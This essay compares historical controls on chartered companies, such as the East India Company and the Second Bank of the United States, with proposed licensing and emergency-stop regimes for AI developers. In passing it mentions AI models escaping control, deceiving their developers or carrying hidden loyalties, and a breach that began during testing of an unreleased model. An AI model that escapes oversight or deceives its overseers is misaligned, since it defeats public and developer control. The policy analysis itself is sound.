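Some governments controlled where powerful people lived and worked instead of relying on the terms of a grant. Under China's rule of avoidance, an official could not serve in his home province. The Qing dynasty also barred posts within 500 li (somewhat under 300 kilometres) of his home. Officials normally moved on after a few years, so they had little time to build a following or learn about the place. A magistrate might not speak the local dialect, and he depended on clerks who were natives of the district and stayed when he left. Limiting officials' local power in this way therefore made the clerks more powerful.

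The Tokugawa shoguns of Japan let most lords keep hereditary domains, but from 1635 they made them spend alternate years in Edo, now Tokyo. A lord's wife and heir had to live there permanently, effectively as hostages. Lords also had to pay for two households and for regular journeys with a large retinue, which left less money for soldiers. The shogun could restrain lords who had their own land and armies without taking either away. In 1862 the government relaxed the system so that lords could spend more on defence against foreign powers, and let their families go home. The shogunate fell in 1867, but it had many other troubles by then, so the relaxation is at most part of the reason it fell.

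### Why a trained model is harder to take back than land

Short terms suited land grants because a village needed little investment from its temporary holder. Even so, iqta holders had little reason to improve land they would soon lose, and the Egyptian state maintained the main irrigation canals itself. A company that has to build a data centre will want a much longer term. Rotation also works only if holders are easy to replace. One sipahi could replace another within a season, but a government may need years to replace an AI supplier.

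A timar or a life tax farm returned to the state when the holder died, at least in principle. A company can exist indefinitely, so a grant to a company returns to the state only if the law sets a date. The company's owners will have the same interest as the Mamluk commanders in turning a temporary right into permanent property, and a government short of money may be willing to sell them the change. Chartered trading companies such as the East India Company bargained with their governments over whether their rights would become permanent.

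Land is also easier for a ruler to take back than a skill, because it cannot move and only one person can collect a given tax from it. When the sultan reassigned a timar, the new holder gained what the old one lost. A dismissed mamluk could still ride and fight, and could offer his services to a rival. But he could use his skill in only one place at a time, and it had taken years to teach and was lost when he died.

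A developer that loses a grant likewise keeps its trained model. Unlike a skill, a model is not lost when its holder dies, and anyone with its weights can quickly copy them and run the copies in many places. A state could order a developer to hand the model to another company, but the developer might keep a copy, and inspectors would find it very hard to prove that it had not. The state can best control the chips and electricity that the model needs to run, because these, like land, are physical things that only one holder can use at a time.

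## Chartered companies and the terms of renewal

A charter is a public act that gives a company the right to exist or operate, on stated terms and often for a fixed period. When the period ends, the government can change the terms or let the charter lapse without proving that the company broke any rule. The English East India Company held charters for more than 250 years and used them to build an empire. Parliament first made a serious attempt to control the company's government of India in 1773, but did not take over that government until 1858.

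### From trade to taxes

Elizabeth I's charter of 1600 gave the East India Company the sole right among English subjects to trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The Company could make rules for its employees and fine or imprison those who broke them. James I made the charter perpetual in 1609, but the Crown could end it on three years' notice if the trade proved harmful to the nation.

Most of the Company's powers of government came from later grants. A charter of 1661 let it send warships and soldiers, and make war or peace with non-Christian peoples. In 1669 the Crown handed it Bombay for a rent of £10 a year. The Company gained the right to mint coins there in 1677, and in 1683 the right to raise armies and impose martial law, although the Crown could still intervene in questions of war and peace. These powers let the Company's officers act without waiting for instructions, which took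 about five months to reach India by ship.

The government also used the charter to raise money. In 1698 it granted the trade to a rival group in return for a £2 million loan. The old company bought shares in the new one, and the two merged in 1709. The merger ended a rivalry that might have made it easier for the government to dismiss either company.

In 1756 the nawab of Bengal, the province's ruler, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it and defeated him at Plassey the next year. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, where between 10 and 20 million people lived. The Company could now use taxes to pay soldiers, who could conquer more land to tax. By 1803 its army had about 200,000 men, roughly twice as many as the British Army, according to a 2026 New York Times essay by the historian William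 Dalrymple, reprinted in DT Next.

### A right of its own

Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, uses the records of all 16,740 meetings of the East India Company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795 to argue that the Company first treated its authority as a privilege delegated by Crown and Parliament, but came to see it as its own right after conquering Bengal. When the directors petitioned Parliament in 1698, they defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances". In 1773 they spoke only of rights. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company was sovereign over a rich and populous country, without mentioning any grant from the Crown. Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal from 1772, claimed that the Company's rights over Benares came from Mughal law and not from any Act of Parliament.

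The change was incomplete, since the directors still cited their charter in 1773 and had written as early as 1689 that tax revenue would make them "a nation in India". But conquest strengthened the claim, because the Company could now argue that Parliament had not given it Bengal and so could not take it away. The House of Commons replied in 1773 that territory acquired by subjects belonged to the state.

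### The loan of 1773

Parliament asked for a share of the proceeds from the Company's conquests before it tried to control them. Under a 1767 bargain, the Company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year and kept its territories. Ministers assumed the Company was rich, but the money was going to its employees. A parliamentary committee later counted almost £6 million that Bengal's princes and other inhabitants had paid out between 1757 and 1766. The Company was also fighting expensive wars, supporting Indian rulers with about £1 million a year, and paying dividends of up to 12.5%.

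A famine in 1770 killed between a fifth and a third of Bengal's people, by different estimates. In July 1772 the directors admitted they were £1.3 million short of what they needed for the next three months, and in August they asked the prime minister, Lord North, for a loan.

The government lent £1.4 million at 4% interest. Until the Company repaid it, dividends could not exceed 6%, and the Treasury would inspect the accounts every six months. The Regulating Act of the same year placed Bengal under a governor-general and four councillors, whom Parliament named in the Act, and provided for a royal court at Calcutta. The governor-general had to accept the majority's decision, as the extract in Fordham University's *An Act For Establishing Certain Regulations* shows. According to Srivastava, the directors said they would rather refuse the loan than accept such terms, but they could not do without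 the money.

The Company's financial distress gave Parliament more leverage than an ordinary renewal would have, because the Company would run out of money within months if Parliament withheld a new loan. But Parliament could not comfortably let that happen, because Company stock supported British public credit. Dalrymple compares the rescue to that of a bank too big to fail. North avoided the question of who owned Bengal and left the trading monopoly alone. His government also passed the Tea Act to help the Company sell its surplus tea in America, which provoked the Boston Tea Party.

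### The Board of Control

The Regulating Act worked badly. The council could outvote the governor-general, Warren Hastings, and it quarrelled with the new court until Parliament reduced the court's powers in 1781. The next year the Commons called for Hastings's recall, but the Company's shareholders kept him in office. Parliament had no easy way to remove him, although it could demand information about his conduct.

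In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox proposed to give seven commissioners complete control of the East India Company, including the power to appoint and dismiss all its employees. Parliament would name the first commissioners. Opponents objected that whoever controlled so many well-paid posts could use them to buy political support. The Commons passed the bill, but George III had the Lords defeat it and dismissed the government.

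William Pitt's India Act of 1784 avoided this objection by leaving most appointments to the directors. It put policy under a Board of Control of two ministers and four other Privy Counsellors. The Board could read the Company's papers, rewrite its dispatches to India, and send its own orders if the directors delayed. The Crown could now dismiss the Company's officials in India, which made them answerable to ministers, and the shareholders could no longer overturn a decision that the Board had approved.

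The Act also declared schemes of conquest contrary to the nation's wishes, but the Company's governors kept annexing territory. The Commons impeached Hastings over his conduct in India. His trial before the Lords began in 1788, and they acquitted him in 1795.

### Twenty years at a time

From 1793 Parliament renewed the Company's privileges for 20 years at a time, and changed the terms at each renewal.

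| Year | What Parliament changed | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1793 | It required £500,000 a year from surplus revenue, which never materialised | Its trading monopoly and the government of its territories |
| 1813 | It opened trade with India to other British merchants and asserted the Crown's sovereignty | The tea and China trades, and the government of its territories |
| 1833 | It ended the Company's trade and made it hold its territories in trust for the Crown | The government of India, and a dividend of £630,000 a year from Indian taxes |
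| 1853 | It set no new term, and opened civil service posts to competition | The administration of India until Parliament decided otherwise |
| 1858 | It transferred the government and army to the Crown | The dividend, until Parliament bought out the shareholders |

Renewal gave Parliament leverage because the Company's privileges would end if Parliament did nothing. The Company had to persuade a majority to vote for renewal, and its opponents knew years ahead when to organise. Before the renewal of 1813, a Commons committee investigated Indian affairs for four years. British merchants, whom Napoleon had shut out of European ports, demanded access to Asia. The Company argued that its trading profits paid for the government of India, but its accounts were so confused that nobody could tell whether it made a profit on anything except tea.

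The renewal of 1793 was much easier for the Company. Britain had just gone to war with France, Indian finances looked tolerable, and the minister in charge was a close friend of Pitt. An expiry date gave Parliament a chance to bargain, but only politicians who wanted to bargain would use it.

Parliament mostly used renewals to take away the East India Company's trade. The main transfers of political power came in 1773, 1784 and 1858, and each followed a crisis, the last being the Indian rebellion of 1857. Parliament had set no fixed term when it renewed the charter in 1853, so it could act at once instead of waiting for a twenty-year term to expire in 1873. The shareholders still did well, because the Act of 1833 had set the price of buying them out at twice the face value of their stock, or £12 million. The Company was dissolved in 1874.

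### Why it took 85 years

Distance was part of the reason, because an exchange of letters between London and India took about ten months, and the Company's officers could start and finish a war in that time. The Company also had many friends in Parliament. An inquiry in 1693 had already found that it used shares to bribe politicians. By Dalrymple's account, about 40% of MPs later owned its stock, and more than a fifth of its directors sat in Parliament at some point. Employees who came home rich, known as nabobs, bought seats, according to Talking Points Memo.

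But large majorities voted for the two Acts of 1773, even with so many shareholders in Parliament. An MP with money in a nearly bankrupt company might well want the government to rescue it and put its affairs in order. Fox's defeat suggests another reason for the delay: politicians did not trust one another with the Company's powers. Pitt's compromise lasted until 1858 partly because it kept thousands of Indian appointments out of ministers' hands.

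### The Second Bank of the United States

The United States ended a powerful chartered company much faster. In 1816, Congress gave the Second Bank of the United States a 20-year charter. The Bank held the federal government's deposits, and its notes could be used to pay taxes. The government owned a fifth of its stock, and the president appointed five of its 25 directors. Nicholas Biddle, the Bank's president, applied for renewal in January 1832, four years before the charter expired, because he believed Andrew Jackson would not dare refuse in an election year. Congress passed the bill, but Jackson vetoed it in July, and the Bank's supporters lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

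The Bank lent money to members of Congress and newspaper editors. It paid Senator Daniel Webster as its lawyer while he defended it in the Senate, and paid for pamphlets and reprints of speeches. Biddle had 30,000 copies of Jackson's veto message printed because he thought it would discredit Jackson. Jackson won the election easily and treated the Bank's spending as evidence that it was too dangerous to keep.

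The Second Bank's charter still had more than three years to run when Jackson refused to renew it, so the Bank then had little to gain by pleasing him. Jackson decided to withdraw the federal deposits, but the charter gave that power to the Treasury secretary, William Duane, who would not use it. Jackson dismissed Duane in September 1833 and appointed Roger Taney, who began placing new revenue in selected state banks and spent down the federal money still held at the Second Bank. The Senate censured Jackson the following March for exceeding his authority.

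Biddle responded by calling in loans, partly because the Bank was losing deposits and partly to make the public demand that the deposits be returned. Credit became scarce and many businesses failed. This turned opinion against the Bank, since it seemed to confirm that one company could harm the whole economy. The Bank's federal charter ended in 1836. It continued under a Pennsylvania charter and collapsed in 1841.

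The lasting harm is harder to establish. The country lost an institution that had restrained lending by state banks and suffered a severe financial panic in 1837. Many historians blamed Jackson, but the economic historian Peter Temin argued in 1969 that inflows of silver and tighter credit in Britain were more important. The United States did not create another central bank until 1913.

Jackson succeeded quickly because other banks could take the government's deposits and the Bank had no army or distant provinces. Parliament had no comparable substitute for the East India Company's administration in 1773. But Jackson also had to replace an official who had used his legal discretion and refused to move the deposits, so his victory is a doubtful model of control by public authority.

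### The Company as a model for AI firms

Dalrymple argues that large technology companies are acquiring the powers of states, as the Company did. He cites Elon Musk's refusal in 2022 to enable SpaceX's satellite coverage near Crimea, which reportedly frustrated a Ukrainian naval operation. He also notes that the biggest technology firms retain about one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. He thinks governments still have the means to control such companies but lack the nerve.

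Some of Dalrymple's comparisons are weak. Nvidia's market value of more than $5 trillion is about the same as Germany's GDP, but this compares the price of a whole company with one year's output. He also cites China as a state that mastered its companies, because it stopped Ant Group's stock market flotation in 2020 and fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba $2.75 billion. This shows what a determined government can do, but China's leaders face no independent court or elected legislature.

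The political scientist Allison Stanger focuses more on how gradually the Company gained power. Her 2025 essay, excerpted in The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, describes how the trading company took on one public function after another until it governed millions of people. She argues that technology companies are repeating this in months, while legislatures still take months or years to hold hearings and write reports. Her main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, through which Musk's staff gained access to federal databases in 2025.

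The history only partly fits this account. The Company rose gradually, but the Crown openly granted many of its powers, including the right to raise armies. Musk's staff likewise had access because a president gave it to them. The government could have refused in both cases, so speed was not the only problem.

### An arm of the state

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *America Doesn't Need a New East India Company* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson. The institute, which favours free markets, follows Adam Smith in tracing many of the East India Company's vices to its position as an arm of the British state. The state protected the Company's monopoly, then rescued the Company, and so came to depend on its success. The institute therefore argues against government shareholdings in AI and chip companies. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) also describes technology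 companies as increasingly instruments of state power, as the Company was for the Crown.

Good evidence supports part of this argument. Parliament took £400,000 a year from the Company before it took any responsibility for how the Company governed Bengal, and after 1773 it wanted its loan repaid. But the plunder of Bengal was at its worst between 1757 and 1772, when the state supervised the Company least. Clive also had no authority from the directors when he accepted the right to collect taxes, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute itself points out. The state's grants made the abuses possible, and its failure to supervise let them continue.

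### How far the comparison holds

In several respects, AI companies should be much easier to control than chartered companies were. They hold no territory and cannot tax people or try them in their own courts. Their offices and data centres are mostly within reach of the governments that would regulate them. A government can send an inspector the same day, whereas an order from London took five months to reach Calcutta.

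AI developers do not need a charter. The East India Company had to return to Parliament or lose its privileges, but a modern company registers under general law and no legislature has to vote to renew it. If a developer ran out of money and asked for help, governments could get the kind of leverage that Parliament had in 1773. But they cannot plan on that, and by then they might depend on the developer too much to let it fail.

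Even if AI companies had charters, 20 years would be too long. A 20-year charter granted when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would not come up for renewal until 2042. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) suggests three-year charters, though for small AI systems run by libraries and other local institutions. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a government would also need the power to act between renewals, as Parliament did in 1784.

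A government that introduced charters now would impose them on companies that already have models, customers and investors. Parliament had a similar problem after the conquest of Bengal, when the East India Company's directors claimed a right to what they already held. AI companies would have a better case for such a claim, since no government granted them a monopoly.

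## Licences and charters for AI developers

Under a licensing system, a company needs a public body's approval before it can lawfully carry out an activity, and the body can later withdraw that approval. Registration only requires the company to provide some information before it proceeds. Some American proposals for AI fall between the two, because they would require developers to undergo tests that have no pass or fail result.

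### How a national bank gets and keeps its charter

American national banks hold charters from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal regulator. Federal law forbids anyone to take deposits from the public unless a federal or state authority has authorised the business and examines it regularly. Deposits are easy to recognise, so there is little room to argue about whether a company has started banking.

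The applicants must then show that the bank should be allowed to open. They file a business plan, evidence of capital and the records of the proposed managers, and the public can comment. If the OCC gives preliminary approval, they have 12 months to raise the capital and 18 months to open. Normally, a separate agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), must also approve them for deposit insurance.

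Government examiners visit each bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is small and well run. Banks pay fees that support this work but do not choose their examiners. Banks must file quarterly accounts, keep a minimum amount of capital and limit their lending to any one borrower. Anyone who wants to buy control of a bank must give the regulator 60 days' notice, and the regulator can object.

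If a bank breaks the rules, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) can order it to stop, fine it, remove its managers or close it. A temporary order takes effect at once, and the bank has ten days to challenge it in a federal court. If the bank contests a final order, the OCC holds a hearing before issuing it, and the bank then has 30 days to appeal to a federal appeals court.

Closing a bank is a credible threat because the FDIC usually finds another bank to take over the deposits. When California's regulator closed First Republic, a state-chartered bank, in May 2023, JPMorgan Chase reopened the failed bank's branches the same day. Customers saw little disruption, but the takeover made the country's largest bank even larger.

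Congress limited US national bank charters to 20 years in the 1860s, extended the term to 99 years in 1922 and made the charters perpetual in 1927, so banks no longer have to renew them. Ottoman tax farms also went from short terms to life terms. With national banks, however, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) kept the power to intervene at any time, which makes an expiry date less necessary.

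A similar system for AI could require licences at several stages. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) gives an example in which Microsoft needs a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI needs one to train a model there and another to release it. Licensing only the release would come too late if a foreign state stole the model during training.

Bank examiners use agreed measures, such as the ratio of capital to assets, but AI examiners have nothing comparable for some of the worst risks. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. There is also no agency responsible for moving a closed AI company's customers to a competitor, as the FDIC does when a bank closes.

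### The rules in force in December 2026

The European Union and China can take an AI product off the market under their AI rules. The American state laws rely on disclosure.

The EU's AI Act lets a company release a general-purpose model without the Commission's approval. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can demand access to evaluate the model, and can then tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

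These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so its recall power is only four months old. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The recall power also depends on the fine, which could reach $12 billion for a company with a turnover of $400 billion.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. All must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the larger developers, but the law gives no official the power to block a model.

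New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and cuts the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. An earlier version would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed the ban. According to OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, which Khan reproduces, Illinois's SB 315 shares requirements with the California and New York laws, which would make it a disclosure law too.

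China requires a security assessment and a filing for any public generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The filing is formally a registration, but it works like a licence because the service cannot lawfully launch until the Cyberspace Administration accepts the filing, and the authorities can suspend the service later. The accompanying standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and requires at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers to be acceptable. Companies do not need to file models they use only internally.

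In October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the United States had no federal AI statute. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, an executive order in June invited developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days, but stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. The administration nevertheless used an export order that month to force Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

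### Five American proposals

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deploying their most advanced systems. Congress has not passed it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan issued an outline in November that would let states keep stricter laws, but that she had not yet published a new text.

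Anthropic has privately shared an early draft bill with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). OpenAI published its own proposal as a policy paper in June. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, released on 1 October, is still a framework without bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

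| Proposal | What needs approval or review | Who can stop a model | Grounds | Court review | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Deployment of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The law itself bars deployment by a developer that stays out of the programme | Failure to take part or supply information | No special procedure | Until the developer complies; the programme ends after seven years |
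| FRONTIER Act | Large developers register; auditors need a licence | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Federal court in Washington, normally only after a final order | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers undergo outside evaluation | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, from three causes | A judge decides before any suspension | No fixed period reported |
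| OpenAI's blueprint | Government evaluation before release | Nobody | None | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Jayapal's charters | Operating as an AI company; releasing high-risk systems | Congress or a new authority by refusing approval; inspectors by ordering a shutdown | Unmet charter terms or unproven safety; none stated for shutdowns | None stated | Ten-year charters; no period stated for shutdowns |

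All pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for binding rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because a Republican president can still refuse to sign.

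### Who could stop a model, and how fast

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use only when there is an imminent danger of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

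The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary finding. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from receiving the request to decide. The provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary could issue a final order only before it lapsed. If both sides used all their time, only five days would remain to issue one. The final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

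These deadlines restrain the Secretary, but the hearing would take place inside the Secretary's own department. Courts could not hear an ordinary challenge until the order was final, and could then overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Anthropic's draft would instead require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge first. This would better protect developers against a mistaken or vindictive order, but it could delay action in an emergency. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

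Both proposals also try to prevent officials from restricting models by other means. The FRONTIER Act bars every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, except through the Act's procedure. But an official who gave a different reason might still be able to use another law, unless a court found that reason to be a pretext.

OpenAI's blueprint would require an evaluation by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Penalties would have to come mainly from liability for severe harm, which the blueprint leaves almost undefined. The blueprint would also override state laws, which Khan warns could happen years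 before the federal methods are ready.

Two other House bills would go further. The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by 30 more, to review a model. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release. That is close to a licence, although a developer could proceed if the government missed its deadline. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

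The Kill Switch Act covers only systems offered to outside users and incidents outside structured testing. It might therefore not have covered the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, because the breach began inside a test with an unreleased model.

### Which proposals limit political leverage

The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and OpenAI's blueprint mainly concern physical harm, cyberattacks and loss of control. None of their grounds for stopping a model would apply if a company made a ministry dependent on its model and then threatened to withdraw the service unless the government dropped a regulation.

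They are also weak against models with hidden loyalties to a developer's leaders, a danger described by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report a model that deceives it in a way that increases catastrophic risk. This requirement would not cover a developer that uses its model to deceive the government. The Act's definition of "catastrophic risk" also excludes lawful federal government activity, so the Act would do little about officials who used AI to entrench themselves by legal means.

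Some of its duties would still help. Large developers would have to disclose their main owners and report every three months on risks from models they use internally. That would give the state information it now lacks, including about models not yet on sale, but the information would concern catastrophic risk.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers a wider range of harms, including serious erosion of civil liberties and of economic competition. But its direct penalty, at least $1 million a day, is for deploying a system without taking part in the programme. The EU's definition of systemic risk is also broad, including harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The code of practice that many developers follow to comply with the EU's AI Act also covers harmful manipulation, which is more closely related to political power than the harms in most American definitions.

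Jayapal's framework addresses political leverage more directly. Under it, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. AI companies could not own businesses in retail, banking or pharmaceuticals, take part in search or social media, or hold stakes in one another. Their boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

Splitting infrastructure from models would affect Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX most, because they both own chips and develop models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so they would have less to sell, although the ban on cross-shareholdings could force their investors to give up stakes. No company would control both layers after the split, but compute owners could still withhold capacity from developers, so their leverage would need separate limits. Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework does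 not yet define an "AI company", and its effect would depend heavily on that definition.

The charter procedure could also create new political pressure, because Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and every company would need reapproval after ten years. A company would have a strong reason to court members of Congress before each vote, as the Second Bank of the United States did. The OCC's supervision of banks, on which Jayapal models the system, avoids this by leaving individual charters to a regulator. Ten years is half the term that Parliament gave the East India Company but still long for AI, so the regulator's powers between renewals would matter more than the renewal.

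### Licensed auditors

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to register, but would license only auditors. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". The auditor would see unredacted records, report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time at least every six months, and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

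The department would have to withdraw an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give auditors a reason to be strict.

Auditors would also have reasons to be lenient. The developer would choose its auditor, and Khan counts only about five frontier laboratories, so an auditor that lost one client might struggle to replace it. The Act would require auditors to be independent of the industry, but it would also shield them from most lawsuits after a catastrophe. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June framework suggested rating evaluators and assigning them to companies so that developers could not shop for a lenient one. CNA reports that Anthropic's later draft bill would let laboratories pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the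 result.

Private auditors could still bring skills that governments lack. Fortune (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit in January 2026 to promote external audits and develop standards for them. Khan suggests that a government team might be faster and more independent, given how few laboratories there are. Bank supervision supports that view, because banks pay for examinations but cannot replace the examiners.

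### The developers' own standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disagree about how much power the state should have. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an agency like the US aviation regulator, with the power to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body under federal oversight, like FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes a US-led international forum that would reward compliance with access to frontier models and markets.

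OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a joint standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites reporting that the companies plan to launch it by early 2027, tentatively as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. It would have no government oversight, and the companies have not said how it would enforce its rules.

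Although the companies took FINRA as their model, FINRA's power comes from the state. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, so a broker whom FINRA expels can lose the right to deal with the public. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. A voluntary AI body could expel a developer, but the developer would keep its models, chips and customers. Such a body might produce good technical standards that a legislature could later adopt, but it would not make its members accountable to public authority.

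Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. 李 also reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments by the safety organisation the three companies are now setting up, and that some people in the industry fear it could become a barrier to competitors.

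### Protection for incumbents

Licensing can protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. A large developer can afford lawyers, auditors and a long wait for approval, but a new one may not be able to. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it entered the frontier tier. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said AI companies could appear to be "moat digging" when they lobbied for regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law.

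Supporters reply that the rules would exempt small companies. The heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act start only at $10 billion of AI spending, at which point an audit is a minor cost. This answers the objection about expense fairly well, but not the concern about companies' influence over the standards, since OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its tests together with the companies it evaluates. Public consultation and written reasons for each change would make such influence easier to see.

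The opposition from Meta and Nvidia also suggests that not all of the largest companies expect to benefit from regulation. But the developers that support legislation have drafted proposals that limit the government's power to stop developers, so legislators have good reason to write their own proposals.

### Licensing and free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks. Federal appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, although they have allowed the government to regulate what the code does. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court accepted film licensing only with strict safeguards. The censor had to go to court quickly and prove that the film was unprotected, and any restraint before the court's decision had to be brief.

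A government could argue that an AI licence regulates a model's ability to help make a weapon rather than the opinions it expresses. That argument is much stronger for a test of hacking ability than for a rule about political content. An American court would very likely strike down a filing system like China's.

Anthropic's draft follows the *Freedman* safeguards most closely, because a judge would rule before any suspension. The FRONTIER Act is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because its provisional orders could last 45 days without ordinary court review. The Act allows claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but it is less clear that a developer could immediately argue that a particular order punished it for its views. Disclosure laws also carry some First Amendment risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that parts of a California law requiring social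 media companies to report on their content policies probably violated the amendment.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Most of these rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Training compute is easy to check, but it becomes a less useful measure as developers learn to get the same capability from less computation, because a dangerous model could then fall below the threshold.

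The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which would exempt more models, but not lower it to cover more. The EU's rules are more flexible because the European Commission can change their threshold and can also designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk.

Entity-based regulation places duties on the company instead of on each model. A company might be covered, for example, if it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A regulator can then examine its security, internal use and management even if none of its models meets a regulatory threshold. This suits the problem of political leverage, since a company's influence comes from its contracts, money and infrastructure as well as from its best model. However, a small company could build something dangerous while spending too little to be covered.

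Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act combine the two approaches. But the FRONTIER Act applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold, so a very rich developer whose models all fell below it would have no obligations under the Act. Covering companies that meet either test would close this gap, though it would also include some that pose little risk.

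### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. A regulator can stop the developer from distributing more copies, but cannot recall those already on other people's computers. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover modified versions of a model, but would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, not unconnected people who already have a copy.

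The state would therefore have to act before publication, which makes the objections about speech and incumbents more serious. A developer of open models also could not meet a requirement to monitor every user, which Smith suggests a licence might include. Such a requirement could amount to a ban on open release. That would remove one check on the largest companies, because a government or business with its own copy of a capable model is harder to threaten with a loss of service.

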